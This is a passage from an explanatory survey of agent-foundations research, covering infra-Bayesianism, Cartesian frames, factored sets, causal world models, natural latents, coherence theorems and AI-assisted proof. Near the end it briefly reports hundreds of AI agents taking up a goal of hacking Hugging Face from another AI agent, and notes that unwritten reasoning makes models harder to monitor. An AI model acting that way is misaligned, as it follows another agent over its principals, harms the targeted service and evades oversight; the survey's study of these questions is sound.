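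Matolcsi has a different worry, which applies when things go unexpectedly well. Suppose an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand but has no model of anything else. It compares its results with the worst that could happen in such a world. If the sun comes out and the agent finds a coin, it is doing better than that. It could then touch the stove and still have no regret, so low regret alone doesn't guarantee that it will avoid the stove.

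More detailed hypotheses can help. Suppose the agent observes a sequence of bits that has a 1 exactly at the square-free positions, those not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1. The agent can't represent this rule, but one of its hypotheses is "every bit at a multiple of 4 or 9 is 0". To illustrate Matolcsi's argument with illustrative numbers, suppose the agent loses 10 points whenever a bit is 1 and loses 1 point whenever it touches the stove.

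Under this hypothesis, the average loss per step is 6.67 points on the worst possible bits and 6.08 on the square-free sequence. A policy of touching the stove whenever the bits looked square-free would lose 7.08 per step on that sequence, which is worse than 6.67, so low regret rules it out. A classical learner whose hypotheses are all finite-state models lacks this protection, because those models all make the square-free sequence extremely unlikely.

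Nobody knows how detailed the hypotheses have to be in general. One proposal is to add hypotheses such as "the average loss from everything apart from the stove is at most x". Matolcsi objects that the average has to be taken over some period of time. If that period is fixed, longer and longer runs of good and bad luck would eventually refute the hypothesis. The period can't be the agent's whole lifetime either, because the definition of learnability requires hypotheses that stay the same as the lifetime grows.

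One reply was that an agent with a rich enough prior ought to touch the stove occasionally, in case doing so has a benefit it hasn't foreseen. An agent with a perfect model wouldn't need to, because it would have no unforeseen benefits to discover. This argument supports some exploration, but it doesn't provide the missing guarantee.

In a companion review, Matolcsi concluded that it is unclear how much infra-Bayesianism improves on classical learning theory, and that very few proved results distinguish its agents from AIXI. He praised its treatment of Newcomb's problem but advised newcomers to try their own approach to embedded agency before studying infra-Bayesianism.

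### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (November 2021, according to LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page) applies this mathematics to naturalized induction, the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner. AIXI's hypotheses predict the agent's observations, so a hypothesis based on physics needs a long extra description, called a bridge rule, that specifies where in the universe the agent is. Kosoy discusses bridge rules and the theory's other motivations in Filan's 2022 interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

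A physicalist hypothesis describes the universe from the outside, together with the results of computations and how these relate to physical events. The theory then derives which computations the universe is running. The agent's own program is one of them, so no bridge rule is necessary. The agent's utility function also applies to computations, which lets its goals survive a change in how it models the world, for example from people and trees to atoms. Matolcsi points out that these hypotheses are not short either, since they include beliefs about the results of computations that the agent hasn't carried out. Kosoy answers that every agent needs such beliefs anyway.

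The most serious objection is that the theory requires the agent's preferences to satisfy a monotonicity principle, which says that running an additional computation never makes things worse. The theory can establish that the universe runs a certain computation, but it can't rule out that the universe runs others too. If the agent disliked a computation, the worst case would therefore always include it, whatever the agent did. Matolcsi, who also wrote *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism*, explains in a separate post how the theory leads to this principle.

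Suppose one of these computations is a person in agony. An agent with monotone preferences can want to replace it with a happy life, because a happy life may add more value. But the agent can't prefer that nothing run in its place, as most people would. A commenter on Matolcsi's review considered this fatal to physicalism as it stands and blamed the attempt to describe an agent's abilities and values with one theory, but thought the account of abilities might work on its own.

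## Partitions, causal graphs and latent variables as models of the agent's world

Infra-Bayesian physicalism locates an agent by which computations the universe runs. A simpler approach is to assume a boundary between agent and world, describe what the agent can do from its side, and then compare different boundaries, such as one around a company and one around an employee.

### Cartesian frames

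Decision theorists often write a choice as a table, with a row for each option and a column for each state of the environment. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, turn this table into a mathematical object. A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a function that assigns a world a · e in W to each pair. For example:

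| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | umbrella, rain, dry | umbrella, sun, dry |
| Leave the umbrella | no umbrella, rain, wet | no umbrella, sun, dry |

An agent can ensure an event if some row lies entirely inside it, and can prevent an event if some row lies entirely outside it. Here the agent can ensure that it stays dry, by taking the umbrella. It can't prevent itself from staying dry, because the sun may shine. It can both ensure and prevent carrying an umbrella, but it can neither ensure nor prevent rain. Swapping rows and columns shows what the environment can ensure and prevent.

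The agent's options depend on how finely W describes the world. If we replace W with a coarser set that records only the weather, both rows become "rain, sun". Garrabrant and his coauthors treat two frames as equivalent if deleting duplicate rows and columns makes them match, so at this level of description the agent has only one option.

Mathematicians already knew these tables as Chu spaces, which they usually study with category theory. A category consists of objects and of arrows between them that one can compose. Here the objects are frames over W. An arrow from a frame with options A and environments E to a frame with options B and environments F is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F back to E, such that

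a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and every f in F,

where ⋆ gives the worlds in the second table. In the paper's example, a driver can take a seaside road or a highway and then discovers a third road through the countryside. Matching each old road and each kind of weather with itself gives an arrow from the old table to the new one.

An arrow from one frame to another preserves what the agent can ensure. If row a ensures an event in the first frame, then a · h(f) is in the event for every f, so row g(a) ensures it in the second. Replacing W by a coarser set is a functor, a map between categories that respects composition, so arrows between frames are still arrows after the replacement. Lawvere's fixed-point theorem also comes from category theory, and one can follow the reasoning in both cases with tables alone.

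Frames can also describe subagents, such as a department of a company, or a person who has fewer options after making a commitment. But within each frame the agent is separate from its environment and chooses freely, as Alexei does with his video game, and the mathematics doesn't determine where the boundary between agent and environment should be. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) says that frames also mostly fail to capture time, and proposes another structure.

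### Factored sets and order in time

One can think of a partition of a set as a question, with one part for each answer. A factorization of a set S is a collection of partitions of S, each with at least two parts, such that however we choose one part from each partition, exactly one element of S lies in all the chosen parts. A finite factored set is a finite set together with a factorization of it.

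The set of bit pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 has four factorizations. Let X partition the set by the first bit, Y by the second bit, and V by their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Choosing one part from each of any two of these partitions picks out exactly one pair of bits, so any two form a factorization. The fourth factorization consists of the single partition D, which separates all four pairs. A set with eight elements has 1,681 factorizations, but a set with a prime number of elements has only one.

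The history of a partition is the smallest set of factors that determines its answer:

| Factorization | History of X | History of Y | History of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| D alone | D | D | D |
| X and Y | X | Y | X and Y |
| X and V | X | X and V | V |
| Y and V | Y and V | Y | V |

Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. One partition comes before another if its history is a subset of the other's. In the third row, for example, X comes before Y.

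Probabilities can show which row applies. Suppose someone sends a bit that is 1 with probability 0.3, and noise flips it with probability 0.1. Let X be the bit sent and Y the bit received. The pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 have probabilities 0.63, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.27. We can calculate from these four numbers alone that the bits differ 10% of the time whatever X is, so X and V are independent. Y and V are not, because the bits differ about 21% of the time when Y is 1 and about 5% of the time when Y is 0. X and V are orthogonal only in the third row, where the sent bit comes before the received one.

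This conclusion holds even with hidden factors. Let H(X), H(Y) and H(V) be the histories in any factored set that determines the two bits.

1. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in H(X) is in H(Y) or H(V).
2. X and V are orthogonal, so H(X) and H(V) have nothing in common. All of H(X) is therefore in H(Y).
3. By the same argument, all of H(V) is in H(Y).
4. V is not constant, so H(V) contains at least one factor. That factor is in H(Y) but not in H(X), so X comes strictly before Y.

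The method assumes that the independence of X and V is not a coincidence. If all four pairs are equally likely, any two of X, Y and V are independent. The method would then require the three histories to be disjoint, which is impossible because any two of the partitions determine the third. Garrabrant expects such distributions to be common in a logical inductor's prices, which makes it hard to use the method to find causal relations between mathematical statements. The paper also leaves open whether a program can always decide which orders in time follow from a given list of independences.

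Histories also distinguish basic concepts from derived ones. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. In a variant of Nelson Goodman's example, a symbol is "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1. The histories of color and number contain one factor each, while the history of "bleen" contains both. This gives a reason to think in terms of color and number rather than bleen.

The paper also defines when an agent can safely assume that an event has happened. The agent's choice must be orthogonal to whether the event happens and, if the event doesn't happen, to everything the agent cares about. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent can't safely assume that the box is full, because its choice affects whether the box is full. In counterfactual mugging, it can't safely assume that the coin landed heads, because what it does on heads affects what it receives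 on tails.

### Causal graphs and variables that determine each other

Judea Pearl's causal graphs, which inspired factored sets, are much more widely used. A causal graph has arrows from causes to their direct effects and contains no cycles. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depends only on its direct causes, its parents in the graph. The probability of a complete outcome is the product

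P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) · … · P(vₙ | parents of vₙ).

An intervention do(X = x) removes X's own table from this product and sets X to x everywhere else, like the surgery on equations in causal and functional decision theory. Levine notes that seeing smoke makes fire more likely, but making smoke with a smoke machine need not. The intervention removes the table for smoke and leaves the table for fire unchanged.

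Pearl's d-separation criterion uses the arrows to find which variables must be independent given which others. One can sometimes infer an arrow's direction from observed independences, but only after someone has chosen the variables. If the only variables are the sent bit and the received bit, an arrow in either direction fits the four probabilities. Adding V doesn't help, because causal graphs work badly when variables determine each other.

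Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, prove this with an example that fits a thermometer in a gas. Let X be the energies of all the particles, Y the temperature (a function of X), and Z a noisy reading of the temperature. Two things are true:

- Given Y, X provides no more information about Z.
- Given X, Y provides no more information about Z, because X already determines Y.

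If d-separation in a graph expresses both facts, it also implies that Z is independent of X and Y together. But the reading depends on the temperature, so no graph expresses exactly the right independences.

A factored space model describes the world as a product of independent sources of randomness, and every variable is a function of these sources. The main theorem states that X and Y have disjoint histories given every value of Z if and only if they are independent given Z under every distribution that keeps the sources independent. It is enough for the independence to hold under one such distribution and all small changes to it. For example, if two coins are fair, the first is independent of the exclusive-or of both, but this independence depends on the exact probabilities and fails if the second coin lands heads 51% of the time.

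Every causal graph can be turned into a factored space. Each variable gets one source of randomness for every combination of its parents' values. A graph with an arrow from fire to smoke has three sources, which determine whether there is a fire, whether there would be smoke with a fire, and whether there would be smoke without one. The "comes before" relation in the factored space then agrees with the direction of the arrows.

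Factored sets also suggest why some counterfactuals seem clear and others don't. If the factors are the sent bit and the noise, changing the sent bit has a clear meaning. Changing the received bit is ambiguous, because changing either factor would do it. The ambiguity is harmless only if the agent doesn't care which factor changes.

### What competent behavior reveals

People often cite a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby as proof that every good controller of a system must have a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that the theorem shows only that some optimal controller is a function of the system's state, and that this function can be trivial. They prove a more precise result for agents that continue to do well when causal mechanisms change. A thermostat is not such an agent, because if someone connects it to an air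 conditioner instead of a heater, it will cool a room that is already too cold.

In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility. An intervention replaces a variable's value by a function of that value, such as a constant or its opposite, or hides some of the agent's observations. One can also choose at random among several interventions, and the agent knows the probabilities. Its regret is the utility it loses compared with the best policy for that case. The theorem assumes the following:

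- The decision doesn't affect any of the environment's variables that influence the utility.
- No single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment's variables.
- The agent's regret is at most δ for every mixture of interventions on all the environment's variables, including those it can't see.

For almost all such problems, the agent's policies then determine an approximate causal model, consisting of a graph and its probabilities, of everything that influences the utility. The model is exact if δ is 0. For small δ, the errors grow in proportion to δ and some weak causal links may be missing. "Almost all" excludes special cases, such as a variable that affects the spread of the utility but not its average. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

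The proof derives the model from the points where the agent switches decisions. Suppose a farmer can spray a crop or leave it alone. Spraying is worth 1 if there is mold and 0 otherwise, and leaving the crop alone is worth 1 if there is no mold and 0 otherwise. An observer who knows these utilities wants to find p, the probability that wet leaves become moldy. Assume p is above 1/2.

1. With probability q the observer wets the leaves, and otherwise removes all mold. The farmer knows q.
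2. Spraying is then better than leaving the crop alone by q(2p − 1) − (1 − q).
3. This difference is negative when q = 0 and positive when q = 1, so a farmer with no regret switches decisions where it equals 0.
4. Solving for p gives p = 1/(2q).

If the farmer switches at q = 0.625, then p is 0.8. The observer can find the probability of mold on dry leaves in a similar way. If the two probabilities differ, wetness is a cause of mold. The observer can repeat this for other variables to find the rest of the graph.

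Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extend the idea to agents that act repeatedly and change their environment. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose its probability of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Then the agent's policy determines P with an error of at most

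√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 1/2 and n = 1,001, even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals P to within about 0.07.

The proof again uses switches. For example, a robot might have to pull a lever 100 times, after its first action commits it to one of two goals: that the lever works at most k times, or that it works more than k times. If the robot's choice changes near k = 70, the lever works about 70% of the time. Single-step goals aren't enough, because the policy of an agent that is optimal only for its next step puts no useful limit on any of these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or choose at random, although the models recovered from randomized agents are less accurate.

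Richens and Everitt call the policy and the causal model "informationally equivalent", meaning that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the model. But as Levine points out, this doesn't establish how the agent represents the model, or whether it does so at all. A lookup table with the best decision for every mixture of interventions would satisfy Richens and Everitt's assumptions just as well as an agent that reasons about causes would.

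Reconstructing the model also requires knowing the utility function. A farmer who always sprays may think mold is likely, or unlikely but very harmful, and behavior alone can't always distinguish the two. The observer also needs exact answers to an unlimited number of questions, and Levine lists a version with finitely many experiments as an open problem. Both settings keep the agent outside its environment, so they don't cover predictors that read its code.

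### Natural latents

A model recovered from an agent's behavior still uses variables someone chose. Two models can make identical predictions with very different hidden variables, a problem W. V. O. Quine made famous. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one model's hidden variables are guaranteed to be translatable into another's.

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the joint probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each of them explains the connection between the observations with a hidden variable, or latent. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

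- Mediation: given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

For example, let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two distant regions of a gas in equilibrium. Measuring either region gives the temperature almost exactly, and given the temperature, the details of one region reveal almost nothing about the other. So the temperature is approximately a natural latent. The bias of a die is approximately a natural latent for two batches of 500 rolls, but not for two single rolls, because a single roll gives little information about the bias.

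Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent Λ is a function of every mediating latent Bob could use if and only if Λ is natural. If Λ is natural, it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Given any value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Two independent variables that are always equal must be constant, so Bob's latent determines Λ. Conversely, suppose Λ is a function of every mediating latent Bob could use. Bob could use X₁, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, so X₁ must determine Λ. By the same argument, X₂ must also determine Λ.

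The theorem also holds approximately, with errors measured in bits. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips and records which side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about that record. Any variable that makes the two batches independent, such as the coin's bias, therefore determines the record to within about 0.12 bits.

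Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. The sent and received bits from the earlier example don't have an exact one. Each bit can take either value whatever the other is, so only a constant satisfies redundancy, and a constant doesn't explain why the bits usually agree. Using the sent bit as the latent satisfies mediation exactly, but the received bit leaves about 0.43 bits of uncertainty about the sent bit, nearly half of the original 0.88.

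Wentworth and Lorell point out that different minds seem to share concepts. Children learn new words from a few examples, and separately trained neural networks develop similar internal representations. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which Levine mentions alongside natural latents, is about how concepts arise from the state an agent uses to make predictions.

### Finding an agent's goals in a new ontology

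Natural latents may help with ontology identification, one of the problems on the 2014 list. Suppose an agent wants diamonds, thinks of diamond as a continuous substance, and then learns about atoms. In a uniform lump, either half is enough to identify the material, and once the material is known, one half gives little further information about the other. The material is therefore roughly a natural latent. If the atomic model makes the same predictions about the two halves as the old one and explains why the halves match, its variables must determine whether the lump is diamond.

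This shows that a translation exists, but not how to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. The agents must also agree on how to divide the world into observations and on what to predict about them. But people often adopt a new theory because the old one made wrong predictions. The theorem allows the agents to disagree about other observations, but guarantees nothing if they disagree about those on which the goal depends.

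A natural latent may also be the wrong target. If the two observations are photographs of a stone, they share the stone's appearance. An agent that took this shared variable as its goal would accept a glass replica, just as AIXI accepts rewards that arrive without diamonds. Other observations could distinguish glass from diamond, but whoever chooses them has to know what the goal was about.

Some goals don't correspond to a natural latent. Someone may care whether a friend is in pain even when the friend hides it so well that only one faint sign reveals it. No second observation determines the answer, so the redundancy condition fails. A different model could then predict everything the friend does just as well without any variables that determine whether the friend is in pain.

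## What theorems about ideal agents show about actual ones

An observer must know the farmer's utility function to work out the farmer's beliefs about mold, and researchers in this field usually assume that an agent has a utility function. The usual justification is a theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. People have also used the theorem to predict how advanced AI will behave, so it is a good test of what mathematics about ideal agents can establish about real ones.

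### Four axioms about preferences

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Write X ≽ Y if the agent likes lottery X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y if it strictly prefers X, meaning that X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X. The mixture pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists the axioms:

- Completeness: for any X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
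- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that

X ≽ Y if and only if Σ X(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ Y(o) · u(o).

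The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale.

For example, suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to a cherry. Let u(apple) = 1 and u(cherry) = 0. By continuity, the banana is better than some mixtures of apple and cherry and worse than others, so the agent is indifferent between the banana and some mixture in between. If that mixture gives a 70% chance of the apple, then u(banana) = 0.7. By independence, this mixture can replace the banana in any lottery without making it better or worse. A coin flip between a banana and a cherry is therefore as good as a 35% chance of an apple and a cherry otherwise.

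Nothing in the theorem forces an agent to satisfy the axioms. The usual reason for expecting it to is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and will pay a cent for each improvement. It starts with vanilla:

1. It pays a cent to swap vanilla for strawberry.
2. It pays a cent to swap strawberry for chocolate.
3. It pays a cent to swap chocolate for vanilla.

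The agent has its vanilla back, is three cents poorer, and would make the same trades again. Levine suggests that competition may eliminate such agents, so the survivors look like utility maximizers even if nobody designed them that way.

A commenter on Thornley's post turned this into a small theorem. Let A(w, w′) be the amount an agent would pay to move from situation w to w′, and suppose no loop of moves has a positive total. If the agent would pay to move from w₁ to w₂ and from w₂ to w₃, then A(w₃, w₁) must be negative, since otherwise the loop through all three would have a positive total. The theorem rules out cyclic preferences, but it assumes the agent has a fixed price for every move, so it can't show that agents must have complete preferences.

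### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The coherence argument about AI has two premises. The first is that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will, in some situation, follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The second is that advanced AI won't follow dominated strategies. Thornley argues that none of the theorems people cite establishes the first premise.

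| Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences that satisfy the four axioms fit a utility function |
| Savage | Preferences that satisfy a similar list of axioms fit a utility function and a probability distribution |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent that breaks the laws of probability, or doesn't update by Bayes's rule, can be led to accept bets that guarantee a loss |
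| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities |
| Complete class theorem | If preferences are complete and transitive, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some distribution that gives every circumstance positive probability |

Only the Dutch book arguments and the complete class theorem involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences, and the complete class theorem assumes completeness.

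Completeness can fail even though an agent always has to choose something. In Thornley's example, someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, they would take the egg as soon as it came with an extra dollar. But they may find the choice just as hard with the dollar added, in which case they have a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

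In 1997, Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for gaps too. Someone trades the egg for the album, then trades the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither trade goes against their preferences, but they end up a dollar worse off.

However, their preferences don't force them to make both trades. They can follow the policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they turned down earlier. Thornley shows that this policy never conflicts with the agent's preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own choices:

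1. Suppose the agent turns down A and moves on to a choice between B and C. It would not have done so if both were worse than A.
2. If B is worse than A, the policy requires C.
3. This goes against the agent's preferences only if C is worse than B. But then C is also worse than A, which contradicts step 1.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson holds in a 2022 book on money pumps that a rational choice depends only on the options still ahead. Thornley answers that the argument about AI makes a prediction, so it works only if real agents ignore their past choices, which they have good reason not to do. Updateless and infra-Bayesian agents also consider possibilities that are no longer open.

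John Wentworth has proposed a simpler policy of trading only for something strictly better. This stops Chang's pump but can make the agent miss out on gains. If it could trade the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar, it refuses the first trade and never gets the dollar. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth describes ideal financial markets as a real case of incoherence without exploitation. Nobody can pump money out of such a market, yet economists have proved that it need not behave like a single agent with a utility function. For example, if one member of a two-person committee loves the egg, the other loves the album, and each can veto a trade, the committee won't swap either item for the other, with or without an extra dollar.

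Several commenters on *There are no coherence theorems* objected to the title. One compared it to saying that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. Another replied that those assumptions matter a great deal in practice, since approval voting escapes Arrow's theorem. Thornley doesn't mind people calling the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem a coherence theorem, as long as they don't use it to support the false premise.

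The first commenter also found completeness reasonable and asked for an example of a powerful, useful system without it. Another commenter offered three: a system that would need too many resources to compare every pair of options, one that imitates people's incomplete values, and one that takes a default action whenever a situation is unfamiliar.

A different reply is that decision theory describes behavior, so gaps in an agent's preferences don't matter. Someone who took the album and now refuses the cheaper egg acts just like someone who always valued the album at least as much as the egg. After enough choices, every gap will look filled. But an observer can detect a gap in a software agent by restarting it many times. The agent sometimes picks the egg and sometimes the album, even when the egg comes with a dollar. No utility function fits these choices, because the agent always prefers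 the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

### Any behavior fits some utility function

The agent that paid to go around in a circle may like trading and not care about flavors. It perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history it produces and 0 to every other history. A rock also maximizes a utility function constructed this way. So we can't predict anything from the claim that a system maximizes expected utility until we specify which outcomes the utility function applies to.

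*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) shows that the claim has content when utility depends only on the final state. The paper's agent moves between states in a deterministic world. Suppose the states are three rooms, the agent can move to any room at every step, and its policy is always to stay where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, it ends there, although it could have ended in any room. If the policy is optimal, the kitchen must therefore be at least as good as the other rooms. The same reasoning applies to each room, so the policy is optimal only if all three are equally good.

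An agent chooses inconsistently between two final states if it could reach both from either of two starting points but ends in one state from the first and in the other from the second. If its policy is optimal, the two states must have equal value. When a chain of inconsistent choices links all the final states, the policy is optimal only if they all have equal value. Otherwise, it is also optimal for some values that are not all equal.

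The proof doesn't use traders or money pumps, and a version of it covers policies that are only nearly optimal. But it requires that rewards depend only on the final state. If the agent can also get rewards along the way, every policy is optimal for some rewards, because one can reward whatever the agent does. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence constrains agents mainly when they act now to influence the distant future. Their theorem leaves out uncertainty, which they expect to make the problem much harder.

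The theorem also doesn't show that an agent without a utility function is making a mistake. An agent with a preferential gap between every two rooms could stay where it is without giving up anything it prefers, even though its behavior doesn't fit any utility function that distinguishes between the rooms.

Rohin Shah had argued that coherence arguments don't establish that AI will pursue goals. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) argues in response that they still imply a pressure in that direction. The strength of that pressure depends on how developers train and use their systems. Reinforcement learning scores actions with a numerical reward, but as Levine notes, the trained agent often doesn't adopt that reward as its own goal. No theorem about preferences can determine which goals a particular training process produces, or whether they concern the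 distant future.

### Whether the field needs experiments

MIRI's researchers used logic to understand reasoning, not to design an AI. They defended starting with theory by comparing their approach to Shannon's ideal chess player. The comparison is imperfect because the rules of chess determine what a perfect player would do, whereas defining ideal behavior is most of the problem for an embedded agent.

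Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the field as somewhere between mathematics and science, since it studies something in the real world almost entirely with proofs. Altair writes that scientists usually observe a phenomenon and look for its laws, while AI researchers already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation, and want to know what phenomena follow from them. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and building one to experiment on would be too dangerous. Altair also holds that existing AI models don't show the relevant behavior, and that decades of ordinary life supply enough data about agents.

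A critic replied that researchers find out through experiments whether their mathematics describes anything. People are fairly capable agents, and current AI models are easy to question. If a theory applies to neither, the critic sees no reason to expect it to apply to the first powerful AI. Answering the important question of which parts of a mind behave like an ideal agent requires data.

Events since August 2025 favor the critic on this point. Levine reports that by May 2026 AI systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person around sixteen hours. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, after getting it from another AI agent rather than from a person. Altair could still say that these systems aren't powerful enough to show what matters, but it is hard to maintain that we can learn nothing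 about goals from them.

Some of the theorems suggest experiments. Researchers could ask a language model the farmer's question for a thousand values of q and check whether its decisions switch at a single value of q, as the theory requires of an agent with no regret.

Altair's best precedent is the theory of computation. Alan Turing worked it out in 1936 without experiments, and people designed general-purpose programming languages before they had general-purpose computers. The critic suspects that computation was a one-off, because people have an intuitive grasp of many things that nobody has managed to formalize so neatly, and we remember the successes. Even in the theory of computation, a proof that an algorithm runs in polynomial time is of little use if the constants are enormous. The bounded version of Löb's theorem has a similar weakness, because nobody knows how large DupocBot's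 budget must be.

Another commenter defended armchair work with a longer list of successes, including Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity, Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, information theory, and Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material is an aperiodic crystal. The commenter added that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that a few great successes can justify many failures. The critic answered that these ideas succeeded because scientists then tested them, corrected them and threw out the bad ones. That answer fits the examples from physics and biology better than those from mathematics. Turing's definition of computation won acceptance without any measurement, but other people's quite different definitions turned out to be equivalent to it, a check that definitions of agency lack.

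By 2017 skeptics were also objecting that, although AIXI and Solomonoff induction come close to complete descriptions of ideal learning, they knew of no case where such a description had helped anyone explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. A neural network may well approximate Solomonoff induction in some sense, but knowing this may not help an engineer predict how the network will fail. Defenders reply that basic science often turns out to be useful in ways nobody predicted, and that people who don't understand what they are building will make mistakes they can't foresee. This reply supports basic research on AI in general, but it doesn't show that studying axioms for ideal agents is the right kind of basic research.

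Few AI researchers had taken up the work by then. MIRI's distance from universities and its unusual writing style may explain part of this, though outside reviewers generally understood its papers' aims. Skeptics also saw more promise in training AI to reason as people do. If that worked well, a theory of ideal reasoning would have little to add. Developers have since trained models on human examples and preferences, but they also use reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers in mathematics and coding, regardless of how the model reaches them. Levine adds that new models increasingly reason without writing their thoughts down, which makes them harder to monitor. Imitating people has therefore not removed the need to understand how these systems reason.

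### What researchers now expect

MIRI now concentrates on education and communication, according to Wyeth (2026) in *We are confused about agency*. Many in the field think theory can't advance fast enough if powerful AI arrives soon, so warning the public matters more. Demski announced in August 2024 that he was leaving MIRI, according to LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* page. The field began at MIRI but continues elsewhere. The same page lists conferences on the subject at CMU in 2025 and 2026 and a fellowship run by the research group Dovetail.

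The field's questions have also changed. In *November 2019 Research Thoughts*, Demski (2019) describes moving away from treating learning and decision-making as separate problems and toward learning theory, where the typical result is a bound on regret. According to MATS, a research training program, Demski's recent work models trust to help clarify when people can justifiably trust an AI.

Wyeth is about 65% confident that researchers are wrong to describe themselves as confused about agency, as they often do. Economics, statistics, game theory and learning theory already share powerful concepts, and he thinks agency may be like biological life, with some common principles and many different mechanisms. He considers expected utility a good theory of ideal agents but doesn't expect an equally clean theory of agents with limited computation. On this view, researchers should work on the specific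 confusions that matter for safety, such as how to build a learner whose knowledge people can read, or what makes a system reliably accept correction.

One commenter thought this was a bad model of scientific progress, because physicists before Einstein had many accurate equations about space and time, and the few anomalies were clues to a better theory. Another argued that a good theory of limited agents should become the theory of ideal agents as the limits go to infinity. Wyeth replied that this describes what a clean theory would look like but doesn't show that one exists. A third commenter pointed out that biologists in 1900 knew a lot about life but not how genes regulate one another, so a large body of knowledge can still lack basic concepts.

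Wyeth also argues that even an agent built on sound theory tends to become opaque as it learns, as an approximation of AIXI would. Its designers could know why it learns well without knowing what it has learned. This counts against the field's original plan because, if Wyeth is right, AI safety depends less on a general theory of agency than on ways to understand one specific agent.

Levine's September 2026 invitation to mathematicians has similarly practical aims. Levine wants AI to be legible, steerable and cooperative, and chose these dry terms because people can hope to define and measure them. The invitation's topics include programs that read each other's code, theorems about world models, and the geometry of neural networks. Levine also warns that until there is a sound science of AI, the safest course may be not to build superhuman systems.

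### When proofs become cheap

Replying to a forum question posted in March, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026), one researcher said that AI models worked best as a better search engine. In this researcher's experience, they found known facts, sometimes combined a few of them into a technically dense proof, and wrote useful code. For new theory they were almost always useless, producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together. After the release of two stronger models, Fable and Sol, a colleague called them definite upgrades at what earlier models already did fairly well, but had not yet judged how well they handled new theory.

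Automated proof has advanced quickly. According to Levine, by September AI systems were taking part in both proof and discovery, and often produced proofs that a computer can check. Levine wrote the invitation with AI collaborators. In agent foundations, AI agents had already written most of the Lean proofs about DupocBot and related bots.

A proof checker can guarantee that a proof is correct, but not that it proves what someone wanted to know. Levine imagines an AI tool for proving inequalities that returns a flawless proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended, and classifies this as a gap in the task's definition. In a subtler example from agent foundations, someone asks an AI to prove in Peano arithmetic (PA) that PA never proves a contradiction. If PA is consistent, this is impossible with the usual definition of provability but easy with Rosser's, and any proof checker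 would accept the proof that uses Rosser's. Trying the two definitions on examples would never reveal the difference.

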